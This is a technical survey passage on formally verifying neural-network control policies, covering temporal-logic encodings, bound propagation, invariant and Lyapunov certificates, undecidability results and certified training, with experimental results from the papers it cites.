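Roehm and colleagues also show that equivalent formulas can give different results when checked. For "p now and q at the next step, or p at the next step", checking the two halves of the "or" separately succeeds only if the next set of states lies entirely in q or entirely in p. An equivalent formula is "p now or at the next step, and p or q at the next step". If p holds now, this version allows some states in the next set to be in p and the rest in q. They therefore rewrite formulas as an "and" of "or"s before checking them.

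Lercher and Althoff check the formula while the tool is still computing the reachable sets. Besides "true", "false" and "unknown", they use a fourth value, "inconclusive", for cases where the tool hasn't computed the relevant set yet. In their example, x lies between 0.4 and 1.6 after 1 second, so "x > 1" is unknown at that time, and the whole formula is still inconclusive. Once the tool has computed the sets up to 1.8 seconds, the formula is true, and the tool can skip the remaining 3.2 seconds.

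### Turning the formula into a network

Hashemi and colleagues avoid the search for a common time by making the formula part of the network. Their encoding, STL2NN, relies on the fact that ReLUs can compute a minimum or maximum:

min(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

The first two terms add up to a + b, and the last two subtract |a − b|. With plus signs on the last two terms, the formula gives the maximum.

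For longer windows, STL2NN compares values in pairs, then compares the results in pairs until one value remains. A maximum over 26 steps takes 25 comparisons in five rounds, which requires 100 ReLUs. The depth of STL2NN therefore grows logarithmically with the horizon and linearly with the size of the formula. Its width can be much larger, because the first layer may have to evaluate every basic statement at every step.

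The unrolled closed loop is a second network, which also passes all earlier states along so that the formula can use them. Joined, the two networks map a starting state to a single number, the margin, which any sound verifier for such networks can bound.

With linear bounds, a shorter encoding is better: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). If the lower line has slope α, this gives

max(a, b) ≥ b + α(a − b) = αa + (1 − α)b.

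The slope α is the weight from before, so α-CROWN finds good weights without special treatment of time. For the margins x and 0.5 − x, the ReLU's input ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. CROWN's usual rule sets α = 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Optimising α gives α = 0.5 and the exact bound of 0.25.

A minimum has no such free choice. Written as a − ReLU(a − b), its lower bound uses the fixed upper line. If a and b vary independently between −1 and 1, this gives

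min(a, b) ≥ (a + b)/2 − 1 ≥ −2,

although the true minimum is −1, which separate checks find immediately. It is therefore better to leave an outermost "always" or "and" out of the network and check its parts one by one.

### The STL2NN case studies

Hashemi and colleagues bounded the combined network with star sets, each defined by a centre, some vectors and linear constraints on the vectors' coefficients. The exact version splits the set at every unstable neuron. The approximate version encloses the neuron's output instead, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

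In the first two problems in the table, a policy must reach a region within a time window while avoiding two other regions. The third is a version of the cruise controller with a recovery rule. If the gap falls below 10 + 1.4 · v, it must exceed 12 + 1.4 · v within 0.3 seconds.

| Problem | Steps | Exact margin | Time | Approximate margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and avoid, 2 variables | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.032 to 0.026 | 35 s |
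| Reach and avoid, 3 variables | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.031 to 0.014 | 43 s |
| Cruise control | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control without air drag | 53 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 s | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 s |

The approximate method failed on both reach problems, where the true margins are tiny, and succeeded on cruise control. The recovery rule for cruise control is less demanding than it looks. A gap can't grow by 16 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a margin of 15.9 means the gap was never too small. Proving "always safe", which needs no "eventually", would have been enough.

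All the plants in the table except the version without air drag are ReLU networks trained on at least a million simulated steps. Their certificates hold for the trained networks, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

Another test used only "always" and "and". A policy had to bring a linear system into six successively smaller regions by step 60. The researchers divided the starting set into 25 squares. Verifying each one took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, for a total of 4.3 hours. No part of this formula requires choosing a time, so the verifier could have checked it step by step without STL2NN.

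For networks with tanh instead of ReLU, Hashemi and colleagues compute an upper bound on how fast the margin can change as the starting state changes. If the margin is at least 0.2 at every corner of a box of starting states and can change by at most 0.4 per unit of distance, it stays positive throughout any box with a diagonal shorter than 0.5. If a box is too large, the method splits it. The trajectories from a box need not all arrive at the same time.

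On a small example with two state variables and a nested "eventually", the method failed on all of the first 4 squares, succeeded on 8 of the next 16, and then succeeded on all the pieces of the remaining 8. The whole process took less than 90 seconds. For a quadrotor that had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps, the method had to check 64 boxes, which took an average of about two hours each. For plants given by general nonlinear equations, the bounds on the rate of change were too loose to give a conclusive result.

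### What nesting costs

Another series of tests used one small plant and policy, with eight hidden neurons each, and made only the formula harder. The state had to visit several regions in order, with a time window for each visit that starts from the previous one. For two regions, the formula is

◇[5,8] (in P₁ and ◇[20,24] in P₄).

There are four possible steps for the first visit and five for the second, which makes 20 timings.

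| Regions | Horizon | Possible timings | Layers in STL2NN | Time, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 10 | 78 s |
| 3 | 35 | 120 | 16 | 1,955 s |
| 4 | 35 | 96 | 18 | 2,369 s |

Adding a third region lengthened the horizon by only three steps but multiplied the running time by 25. The number of layers predicts running time poorly, because each comparison between two times can be an unstable neuron, and the exact method may have to follow both outcomes. Moving the last of the four windows just one step later produced margins from −0.33 to 0.10, so some starts satisfied the formula and others violated it.

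The recovery formula from the first section,

□[0,2] (not safe → ◇[0,1] □[0,2] safe),

shows where the comparisons come from. With 0.1 s steps, the inner "always" can start at any of 31 steps and needs 20 comparisons for each, or 620 in total. "Eventually" adds 10 at each of 21 steps, the arrow adds one at each, and the outer "always" adds 20. That makes 871 comparisons, whereas "always safe" over the same 5 seconds needs 50, or none if the verifier checks the steps separately. A comparison adds an unstable neuron only if either number can be the larger one, so a run that stays far from the limit is much easier to certify than the count suggests.

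Writing out all the combinations instead of encoding them is impractical in general because there can be too many. Banerjee and Singh note that an "or" of n parts, each an "and" of m conditions, leads to mⁿ subproblems. If the goal is a rectangle, with one condition for each of its four sides, and the policy may reach it at any of 26 steps, there are 4²⁶ subproblems, or about 4.5 quadrillion. They use only a small selection of the subproblems, which keeps the result sound but can make the bound looser.

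"Until" is an exception, because most of its combinations are redundant. Suppose φ U[0,10] ψ has to hold from step 0, and let φₖ and ψₖ be the margins of φ and ψ at step k. The definition has 11 possible arrival steps with between 1 and 11 conditions each, so writing out the combinations gives 11!, or about 40 million. But the margin also equals the smallest of these 11 numbers:

- max(φₖ, ψ₀, …, ψₖ) for each k from 0 to 9
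- max(ψ₀, …, ψ₁₀)

In words, ψ holds at some step, and at every step before the last, either φ holds or ψ has already held. The verifier can check the 11 maxima separately and optimise the weights for each. The robot example at the start of this section has three steps instead of 11. Its maxima are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the smallest is again 0.1.

For nested "eventually" operators, it makes sense to simulate one run, note when it visits each region, and try to prove that every run is in those regions at those steps. This replaces the whole formula with separate checks that must all pass. If any check fails, the verifier can split the starting set, choose new times for each piece, and encode the full formula only for the pieces it still can't prove.

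General verifiers are a natural tool for that last step. Hashemi and colleagues suggest CROWN for networks with other activation functions, and the branch and bound that Li and colleagues describe for α,β-CROWN applies to a margin as it does to any other output. Other recent work requires less knowledge of the plant but gives up certainty. *pacSTL* (2025) estimates reachable sets from data, then passes the resulting ranges through the formula as Baird and colleagues do. Because the sets are estimated, its bounds on the margin hold only with a stated probability.

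## Properties with no time limit

A cruise controller should keep its distance for as long as it runs, not just for 5 seconds. Unrolling the loop can't prove this because there is always another step to bound. No algorithm can decide such properties for every closed loop, but a verifier can often prove them for a particular loop by checking a single step from every state in a suitable region.

### Why no algorithm works for every loop

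Schilling and Zimmermann prove undecidability using a plant whose next state is just the policy's action. The difficulty comes entirely from the policy, because a ReLU network in a loop can run any computer program.

The programs in the proof run on a two-counter machine. Its memory holds two whole-number counters, c₀ and c₁, and the number p of the current program line. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that isn't zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

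The state of the closed loop is (p, c₀, c₁), and each run of the policy carries out one line. A simplified version of the construction shows how. For any whole number p, the expression

a = ReLU(p − 4) − 2 ReLU(p − 5) + ReLU(p − 6)

is 1 if p = 5 and 0 otherwise. If line 5 adds 1 to c₀, the network outputs c₀ + a. If line 5 subtracts 1, it outputs ReLU(c₀ − a). If line 5 jumps when c₀ is zero, the neuron ReLU(a − c₀) outputs 1 only when line 5 is current and c₀ is zero, and the network uses it to change p. The network does this for all lines at once, but only the current line has any effect. If the bad set contains the states where p is the number of the "stop" line, the loop reaches the bad set exactly when the program stops.

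Schilling and Zimmermann's network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop has a single starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs, but the loop then needs seven turns to compute what the six-layer version computes in one.

A particular program can still be easy to analyse:

- Line 0: add 1 to c₀.
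- Line 1: if c₀ = 0, go to line 3.
- Line 2: if c₁ = 0, go to line 0.
- Line 3: stop.

This program never stops, because c₀ is at least 1 whenever line 1 runs. An invariant can prove this, but simulation can't, since c₀ keeps growing and no state ever repeats. One such invariant is the set of all states in which p is 0, 1 or 2, c₁ is zero, and c₀ is at least 1 if p = 1. One step from any of these states leads to another of them, and none of them is at line 3.

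If the plant is piecewise linear, an algorithm can detect every loop that can reach a bad state. The reachable set at each step is a finite union of shapes with flat sides, so a program can compute these sets exactly, one step after another, and stop when one of them overlaps the bad set. If the loop is safe, the program runs forever. A problem with this kind of one-sided algorithm is called semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the problem is also semi-decidable for all plants that a finite automaton can describe by reading the binary digits of the state, including plants that switch between several linear modes.

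A time limit makes the problem decidable again. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, prove this for every bounded formula and every piecewise-linear loop, even with several policies, policies with memory and an unpredictable environment. They encode the loop as a mixed-integer program whose number of variables grows linearly with the horizon. They also found an error in an earlier undecidability proof for policies without memory. The proof relies on building a discontinuous function from ReLUs, but ReLU networks are always continuous. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction avoids this error because it needs the right values only at whole numbers.

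### Conditions on a single step

Let g(x) be the state that follows x in the closed loop. Recall that an invariant proves safety if it contains every starting state and no bad state. A set I is an invariant if

g(x) ∈ I for every x ∈ I.

Xie and Alanwar's certificates for texts of any length use the same idea for a network's memory.

A barrier function B describes the invariant by a number, so that I contains the states with B(x) ≥ 0. It must be at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every bad state, and B(g(x)) ≥ 0 must hold whenever B(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time there is no next step, so the condition limits the rate at which B changes:

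rate of B at x ≥ −αB(x) whenever B(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant α > 0. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 1, for example, it can lose at most 63% of its value in one second, so it never becomes negative.

A Lyapunov function V proves that runs converge to a target state x*. It is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. If κ = 0.1, V loses at least 10% of its value at every step.

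All of these conditions are inequalities that must hold for every x in a region, so bound propagation can check them. The graph contains the policy and the plant once and the certificate function twice, at x and at g(x). It covers only one step, so the bounds can't grow from step to step.

### A worked example

The turning loop from the section on growing bounds is

next h₁ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂), next h₂ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁).

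Its step-by-step boxes grow, even though every run spirals towards the origin. Let V = h₁² + h₂². Algebra gives V(g(x)) = 0.72V(x), so V falls by 28% at every step.

A verifier doesn't do this algebra. It replaces the squares with linear bounds and splits the region. Suppose the region is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the verifier cuts it into smaller squares of side w. On a small square centred at (a, b), tangents and chords give

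V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ 0.28(a² + b² − w|a| − w|b|) − 0.72w².

With w = 0.25, this bound is positive on 48 of the 64 squares. The other 16 surround the origin. Halving the sides of those 16 gives 64 new squares, of which 48 pass and 16 fail, and the same happens in every later round. The unresolved area keeps shrinking but never disappears, because V is already zero at the origin and can't fall below that. After 469 bound computations, the unresolved area extends only 0.008 from the origin in each direction. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check.

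The proof also has to rule out runs that leave the region. From the corner (1, 1), the next state is (1.2, 0), which lies outside the large square, where the verifier has checked nothing. The disc V ≤ 1 avoids the corners. The condition to check for every x in the square, apart from the small neighbourhood, is then

(V(g(x)) < V(x) and g(x) is in the square) or V(x) > 1.

The corners satisfy the second part. Checking this takes 32 more bound computations. Every run from the disc therefore stays in the disc and eventually remains within 0.014 of the origin. The step-by-step boxes, starting from the same square, are 38 times as wide after 20 steps.

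### Using α,β-CROWN for these conditions

The "or" in the example follows a general method from Li and colleagues. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but a certificate's conditions apply to sets such as V ≤ ρ, which can have any shape. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in the surrounding box would often make a valid certificate fail. The method therefore rewrites "if x is in the set, the condition holds" as "x is outside the set, or the condition holds". After splitting the box, the verifier can prove the first part on some of the smaller boxes and the second part on others.

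In continuous time, a run could also leave through a side of the box. The verifier therefore has to show that the motion doesn't point outwards wherever the set V ≤ ρ touches a side.

In continuous time, the condition for a barrier or Lyapunov function contains the function's gradient. When the function is a neural network, auto_LiRPA adds the gradient calculation to the computational graph and bounds its operations like any others.

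Li and colleagues also cover disturbances. Suppose V falls by 20% at each step, but a gust of wind can add as much as 0.1. If V is at most 0.5, the next value is at most 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the set V ≤ 0.5 is an invariant. The verifier must treat the disturbance as an extra input. Contraction means that any two nearby runs approach each other. Proving it requires even more inputs because the condition involves two states at once, so for a plant with four state variables, the region has eight dimensions.

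### The cost of covering a region

An invariant must be checked everywhere, and it can be much larger than a reachable set, which often covers only a small part of the state space. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much computation this takes when the barrier function is a neural network with tanh activations.

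A control barrier function requires only that some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition at each state. The condition is linear in the action, so checking the ends of each action's range is enough. Such a certificate proves that a safe action exists, but not that a given policy takes it. To certify a policy, the verifier has to check the condition with the policy's own action.

The method bounds the barrier function with CROWN and its gradient with a similar pass over the layers' derivatives. It replaces the plant's equations with a linear approximation plus an error interval. The regions are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and the corresponding shapes in higher dimensions. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition on a region, the method cuts the region at its longest edge. Most cuts occur where the barrier function or its condition is close to zero.

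The table compares the method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. Vertovec and colleagues ran everything on a desktop computer with a GTX 1060, an old consumer graphics card.

| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
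| 2, with a choice of action | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 4, with a choice of action | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method proved every condition over the whole state space, and it was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases where dReal finished. The larger network took about ten times as long per region as the small ones, but the number of state variables matters more. The system with four variables, a cart and pole, needed 119 times as many regions as the system with three, a drone that has to avoid an obstacle. This is only a rough guide because the two systems also differ in other ways. If two more variables each raised the count by the same factor, a system with six would need about 43 billion regions and nearly a year on the same card.

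The cart-pole result also doesn't show that the pole stays upright, because its safe set limits only the cart's position, to within 2 metres of the centre.

Stability proofs can be much quicker when the networks are small, as with the 275-parameter drone controller in the 2026 competition.

### Policies with memory

If a policy has memory, the state of the loop includes that memory. An invariant for a cart and pole whose policy has 32 memory values has 36 dimensions, far too many to divide the state space into small regions. Hosseini and colleagues therefore combine bound propagation with mixed-integer programs.

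A small example in their paper shows why they need both. A network receives two inputs between 0 and 1 at every step and updates a memory value z, which starts at 0:

next z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

With intervals, the first inner term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the bound on z rises by 1 at every step. This bound proves z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. In fact, z always stays at 0, because the two inner terms add up to −2x₁ if x₂ is larger than x₁ and to −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise, and neither sum is positive.

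The first method, "bound propagation through time", computes one box after another for the state and the memory together. If it can't prove the property, a mixed-integer program encodes the whole run exactly. The boxes can still simplify this program. In the example, they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged and needs no 0-or-1 variable.

Formulas without a time limit need other arguments as well. The table shows which ones the paper uses for the two basic operators.

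| Property | To prove it | To disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | find an invariant in which φ holds everywhere | find a run that violates φ within k steps |
| Eventually φ | show that every run satisfies φ within k steps | find a lasso or an invariant in which φ never holds |

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, with the memory also back at its earlier value, without ever satisfying φ. In a deterministic loop, the run must then repeat the same cycle for ever. If the environment is unpredictable, the run can still repeat for ever, because the environment can make the same choices again. Finding no lasso does not prove that every run eventually satisfies φ, since a run can continue for ever without satisfying φ or repeating a state, as in the counter program.

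Lasso search can't rely on bound propagation, because the repeated state might exist only in the over-approximation. Both visits to that state must also belong to the same run, but the algorithm as printed only tests whether the sets of states at two steps overlap. Suppose x starts between 0 and 2 and grows by 1 at every step. The sets at steps 0 and 1 overlap, but no run returns to an earlier state, and every run eventually passes 10. The mixed-integer program can avoid this error by using one set of variables for the whole run and requiring the states at the two steps to be equal.

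Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first search begins with the starting set and adds the reachable set of each further step until a step adds nothing new. For the loop next x = 0.5x, with starts between −1 and 1, the first step adds nothing new because its reachable set lies inside the starting set. The second search begins with all possible states and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. If every state it can reach after k steps is safe, only the first k steps from the real starting set need a separate check.

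### Experiments with memory and temporal logic

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on standard reinforcement learning tasks with recurrent policies and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. They replaced the plants' curved functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results for the original plants depend on the approximation error.

In the cart-pole task, the pole's angle had to stay below a limit forever, and the cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The four limits tested ranged from π/40 to π/10. A policy with one layer of 16 recurrent neurons failed all four, and the program showed each failure in less than 3 seconds. A policy with two such layers satisfied all four, and each proof took between 5 and 12 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, the program found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two of the wider ones.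 The proof for the strictest limit also covers those two, because a pole that stays within π/40 stays within any wider limit.

The "eventually" property was harder to check. It required a pendulum with an uncertain starting position to swing upright at some time, and the program searched up to 20 steps ahead. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 cases. The mixed-integer program took between half a minute and three minutes per case with 10 recurrent neurons, and between 36 minutes and almost two hours with 20. With two layers of 10, it timed out on three of the four cases. Because the starting position is uncertain, a negative verdict is reliable only if the program requires both visits of a lasso to belong to the same run.

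The third task had a time limit. A lunar lander in wind had to be tilted less than a given angle after exactly t steps, for t from 1 to 10. Bound propagation alone settled 7 of the 30 cases, all with t at most 3, in at most 0.2 seconds each. Its ranges also sped up the mixed-integer program used for the rest. At 10 steps, the program took 396 to 553 seconds with bound propagation and 1,392 to 2,241 seconds without it. The paper describes the speed-up at longer horizons as about an order of magnitude, but at 10 steps it is a factor of 3.5 to 4. An older method, which copies the recurrent network for every step, timed out from six steps onwards.

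In the last task, two or four agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks. The program checked two nested formulas with time limits for the first agent. The first formula requires the agent to keep coming back to a landmark, and the second requires it to eventually reach one and stay. As printed, the second formula held and the first failed. That is impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark is also there again and again, so the two formulas are probably swapped. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

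### Ranking functions

In these experiments, "eventually" could be proved only by showing that every run succeeds within a fixed number of steps. A ranking function proves it with a condition on a single step. The function assigns a number R(x) ≥ 0 to each state x outside the goal, and every step from such a state must either reach the goal or lower R by at least a fixed amount d > 0. A run from x therefore reaches the goal within R(x)/d + 1 steps.

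This also removes the need for a common arrival time, which caused trouble in the section on temporal formulas. In that section's example, cars start between 0 and 3 and have to reach the stretch from 4 to 5. Suppose their speed can now change at every step, to anything from 0.5 to 1.5. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car moves between 0.05 and 0.15 per step, so it can't jump over the goal. R(x) = 4 − x falls by at least 0.05 per step, so every car arrives within about 80 steps, or 8 seconds. The verifier only has to check a single step from each position between 0 and 4, whereas the reachable sets soon become too wide to fit inside the goal.

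The fixed amount d is essential. In the loop next x = 0.9x, x falls at every step, but a run that starts at 1 never reaches 0. For the same reason, a Lyapunov function proves that runs reach every neighbourhood of the target, however small, but not that they reach the target itself. In the turning loop, V falls by 28% per step, so a run that starts with V = 1 has V below 0.01 after 15 steps.

A verifier can prove some nested formulas by combining invariants and ranking functions. To prove that a loop visits a goal again and again, it is enough to find an invariant and a ranking function that decreases everywhere in the invariant outside the goal. The run is still in the invariant after each visit, so it must reach the goal again. To prove that φ eventually holds for ever, the verifier can use a ranking function to show that every run reaches an invariant in which φ always holds.

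### Finding the certificate function

All of this requires a suitable function. For some plants, an engineer can start from the physical energy. Sum-of-squares programming finds functions automatically, but generally only if both the plant and the function are polynomials. A neural network can represent many more functions and can be trained to satisfy the conditions.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this as a general method with two parts. A proof rule gives the conditions that a function must satisfy for a property to hold, such as those given above for barriers, Lyapunov functions and ranking functions. The certificate is a neural network that satisfies them. A program trains the network on sampled states and passes it to a verifier, which either proves that the conditions hold for all states or returns a state that violates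 them. The program then adds that state to the training data and trains the network again. It can train the policy at the same time.

Unreliable training does not make the proof unsound, because the verifier checks the final network. A counterexample shows only that this function fails, so the property may still be true and another function may prove it. Abate therefore considers it important to find out for which rules a certificate exists whenever the property is true, and describes this as a newer and less explored area.

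The training method also affects how long verification takes. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN verified a model for a two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster when training had used the verifier's bounds as well as counterexamples.

Much of the work Abate describes concerns plants with random behaviour. For these, the certificate is usually a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. If this quantity is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 at every bad state, the plant has at most a 1% chance of reaching a bad state, however long it runs. Other supermartingales prove that a run reaches a goal with probability 1, or visits it again and again. Abate's group has extended these rules to all properties that a finite automaton can express, including every formula of linear temporal logic.

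In Abate's account, general solvers such as dReal check the network. Results from Vertovec and colleagues, including Abate, suggest that bound propagation can do this check instead when the plant has only a few state variables.

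## Training a policy so that it can be certified

A verifier has to take the policy's weights as they are, but training can choose weights that are easier to bound. This need not change what the policy does. Suppose a policy has two hidden neurons that compute the same value, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and its action is

u = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

With w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −5.5, the action u is always −0.5 ReLU(x). It is the same with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −0.5, so the two policies behave identically in any simulation. For x between −1 and 1, the true range of u is −0.5 to 0. Intervals and linear bounds both give this range for the second policy. For the first, intervals give −5.5 to 5, and linear bounds with the best slopes give −2.75 to 2.5.

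Ordinary training leaves the choice between pairs of weights with the same sum to chance, because its loss depends only on w₁ + w₂. If training also penalises the width of the interval, |w₁| + |w₂|, then moving the weights from 5 and −5.5 to 4 and −4.5 lowers the loss without changing any action.

### The certified loss

Researchers developed certified training for image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2021. If i is the right class, the usual training loss is

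ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−(fᵢ − fⱼ))),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Certified training replaces each difference fᵢ − fⱼ with its computed lower bound mⱼ over the perturbation set. The result is at least as large as the loss at any input in the set. Bound propagation uses only ordinary differentiable operations, so the same software that trains networks can compute how each weight affects the bound.

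In the earlier example of a car that either keeps its speed or brakes, "keep" scores 0.3 higher than "brake" at the observation itself and 0.1 higher in the worst case. A verifier that subtracts the two score ranges can only guarantee a margin of −0.1. The losses for these three margins are 0.55, 0.64 and 0.74. Training against simulated attacks lowers the highest loss an attack finds, which is at most 0.64. This doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss, because a better attack might find a higher one. Certified training lowers the 0.74, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

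### Why loose bounds often train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared training with several kinds of bounds on one network for handwritten digits, where every pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its full range. They scored the tightness of each kind on a separate network with ordinary training, and a higher score means tighter bounds.

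| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Test images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals, then one backward pass | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They also prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a method whose bounds are always tighter could never do worse, so the trouble must lie in the optimisation. One cause is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For a neuron with l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 switches CROWN's lower line from slope 0 to slope 1. The neuron's lower limit drops from 0 to −1, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect this drop. The interval changes only from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01]. Fast-Lin's slope doesn't jump, but its bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which also makes gradient steps less reliable.

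Intervals have their own problem. They are extremely loose at the start of training, which can make it diverge. CROWN-IBP, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, therefore mixes two lower bounds:

m = (1 − β) · m(intervals) + β · m(intervals, then one backward pass),
loss = κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss at m.

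An average of two lower bounds is still a lower bound, so the loss stays sound. The perturbation size ε grows from zero during training, while β usually falls from 1 to 0, so training relies on the tighter bound at first and the smoother one later. On the digits, this reduced the share of uncertified images from 8.5% with intervals alone to 7.0%. For small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and the share fell from 55% to 46%.

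Later methods gave up soundness during training. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), the leading ones deliberately shrink the interval bounds until they are no longer sound, because this restricts the network less. This is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. The paper's own method smooths the loss so that training can use tight bounds. Nevertheless, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes intervals as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

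### Training through reachable sets

For a closed loop, the loss can depend on the reachable sets. Suppose the state must avoid the stretch from a to b, and its computed range at some step is l to u. One possible penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0),

which is zero exactly when the range misses the inside of that stretch. If the forbidden stretch is 2 to 3 and the range is 1.5 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3. A gradient step changes the policy's weights so that u falls, which moves the range out of the forbidden stretch.

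Chaudhury and colleagues train policies entirely in this way, with no reward from the environment. In each training round, CROWN computes a box for every time step. The loss adds up how far the centres of the boxes are from the goal, how much the boxes overlap with obstacles and with the goal, and how large they are. In one test, a simple vehicle had to drive from near (0, 1) to (7, 7) past two obstacles. A linear policy avoided the obstacles in all sampled runs, but its boxes overlapped one of them. A network with 64 hidden neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes missed both obstacles. The section on growing bounds described two policies with nearly identical runs and very different boxes. They were trained with weights of 4 and 0.05 on box volume in the loss.

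Another term penalises changes from one box to the next late in the run. In another task, training with this term gave a box at step 23 that lay inside the box at step 22, which makes the earlier box an invariant. The invariant is 5.5 units long around a goal of length 1, so it proves that the vehicle stays in that box forever but not that it stays in the goal. The paper shows individual policies but no success rates over repeated training runs, so the method's reliability is hard to judge.

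Volume is also an imperfect measure of looseness, because a box 0.01 wide and 100 long has the same volume as a square of side 1. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* instead adds up the widths of all boxes in a run, V, and penalises ln(1 + V). The logarithm prevents a few runs with enormous bounds from dominating training. The rest of the loss penalises prediction errors if the network models the plant, or departures from an existing controller if it is a policy. Training starts with a horizon of one step and large starting sets, then lengthens the horizon and shrinks the sets to their intended size.

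This training was tested on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and on a quadrotor, with 1,000 random starting sets. The certified networks performed slightly worse than ordinary ones but had much tighter reachable sets. The gain fades beyond the horizon used in those tests. For the quadrotor controller, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the volume that sampled runs filled, but 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42% of runs with infinite bounds. Splitting the starting angles into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

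### Lengthening the horizon step by step

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, add a penalty on reachable sets to ordinary reinforcement learning. They start from a policy that already performs well and divide the starting set into cells. At stage k, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the state after k steps from each cell. They then train the policy on a loss that combines the reward with a penalty for the cells whose bounds touch the unsafe set. They move to stage k + 1 when every cell passes or the stage reaches its limit on attempts.

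Training for step 30 can undo what the policy learned for step 10. The method therefore keeps a list of cells that came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps and continues to train on them. To save memory, it also draws a new box every few steps and computes gradients only through the steps since the latest box. For a lane-keeping car, this cut the time for 20 training rounds with a 20-step horizon from 186 seconds to 25.

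Some cells may still fail at the end. The method groups them by the constraint they violate and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. The starting state then determines which policy the system uses. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, a single policy covered 75% of the cells, and additional policies covered the rest.

The comparison below is with five methods for safe reinforcement learning that don't use bounds in training. Each "best other" figure is the best of the five in that column, so a row's two such figures can come from different methods.

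| Task | Steps certified | Best other | Reward | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

A step counts as certified only if the proof covers the whole starting set, which exaggerates the gap in lane following. Four of the five other methods had certificates for more than 98% of that set over all 80 steps. The gap is real on the 3D quadrotor, because four of the five had no certified cells at 15 steps. All the plants are small ReLU networks that approximate the original equations, and the certificates apply to those networks.

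### A procedure

Together, these papers suggest the following order of work:

1. Choose the starting set and the horizon from the task. The horizon has to be long enough for a bad action to do its damage.
2. Train the policy for performance first. Then add the penalty on reachable sets for a single step, and lengthen the horizon whenever the bounds pass. Keep near-failures from earlier steps in the training data.
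3. Use fast bounds in training and a tighter method for the final check, such as branch and bound or several unrolled steps. Training may need the bounds 20,000 times, while the proof needs them once.
4. Where the check fails, split the region and search for a real counterexample. Retrain on the regions that still fail, or give them a policy of their own.
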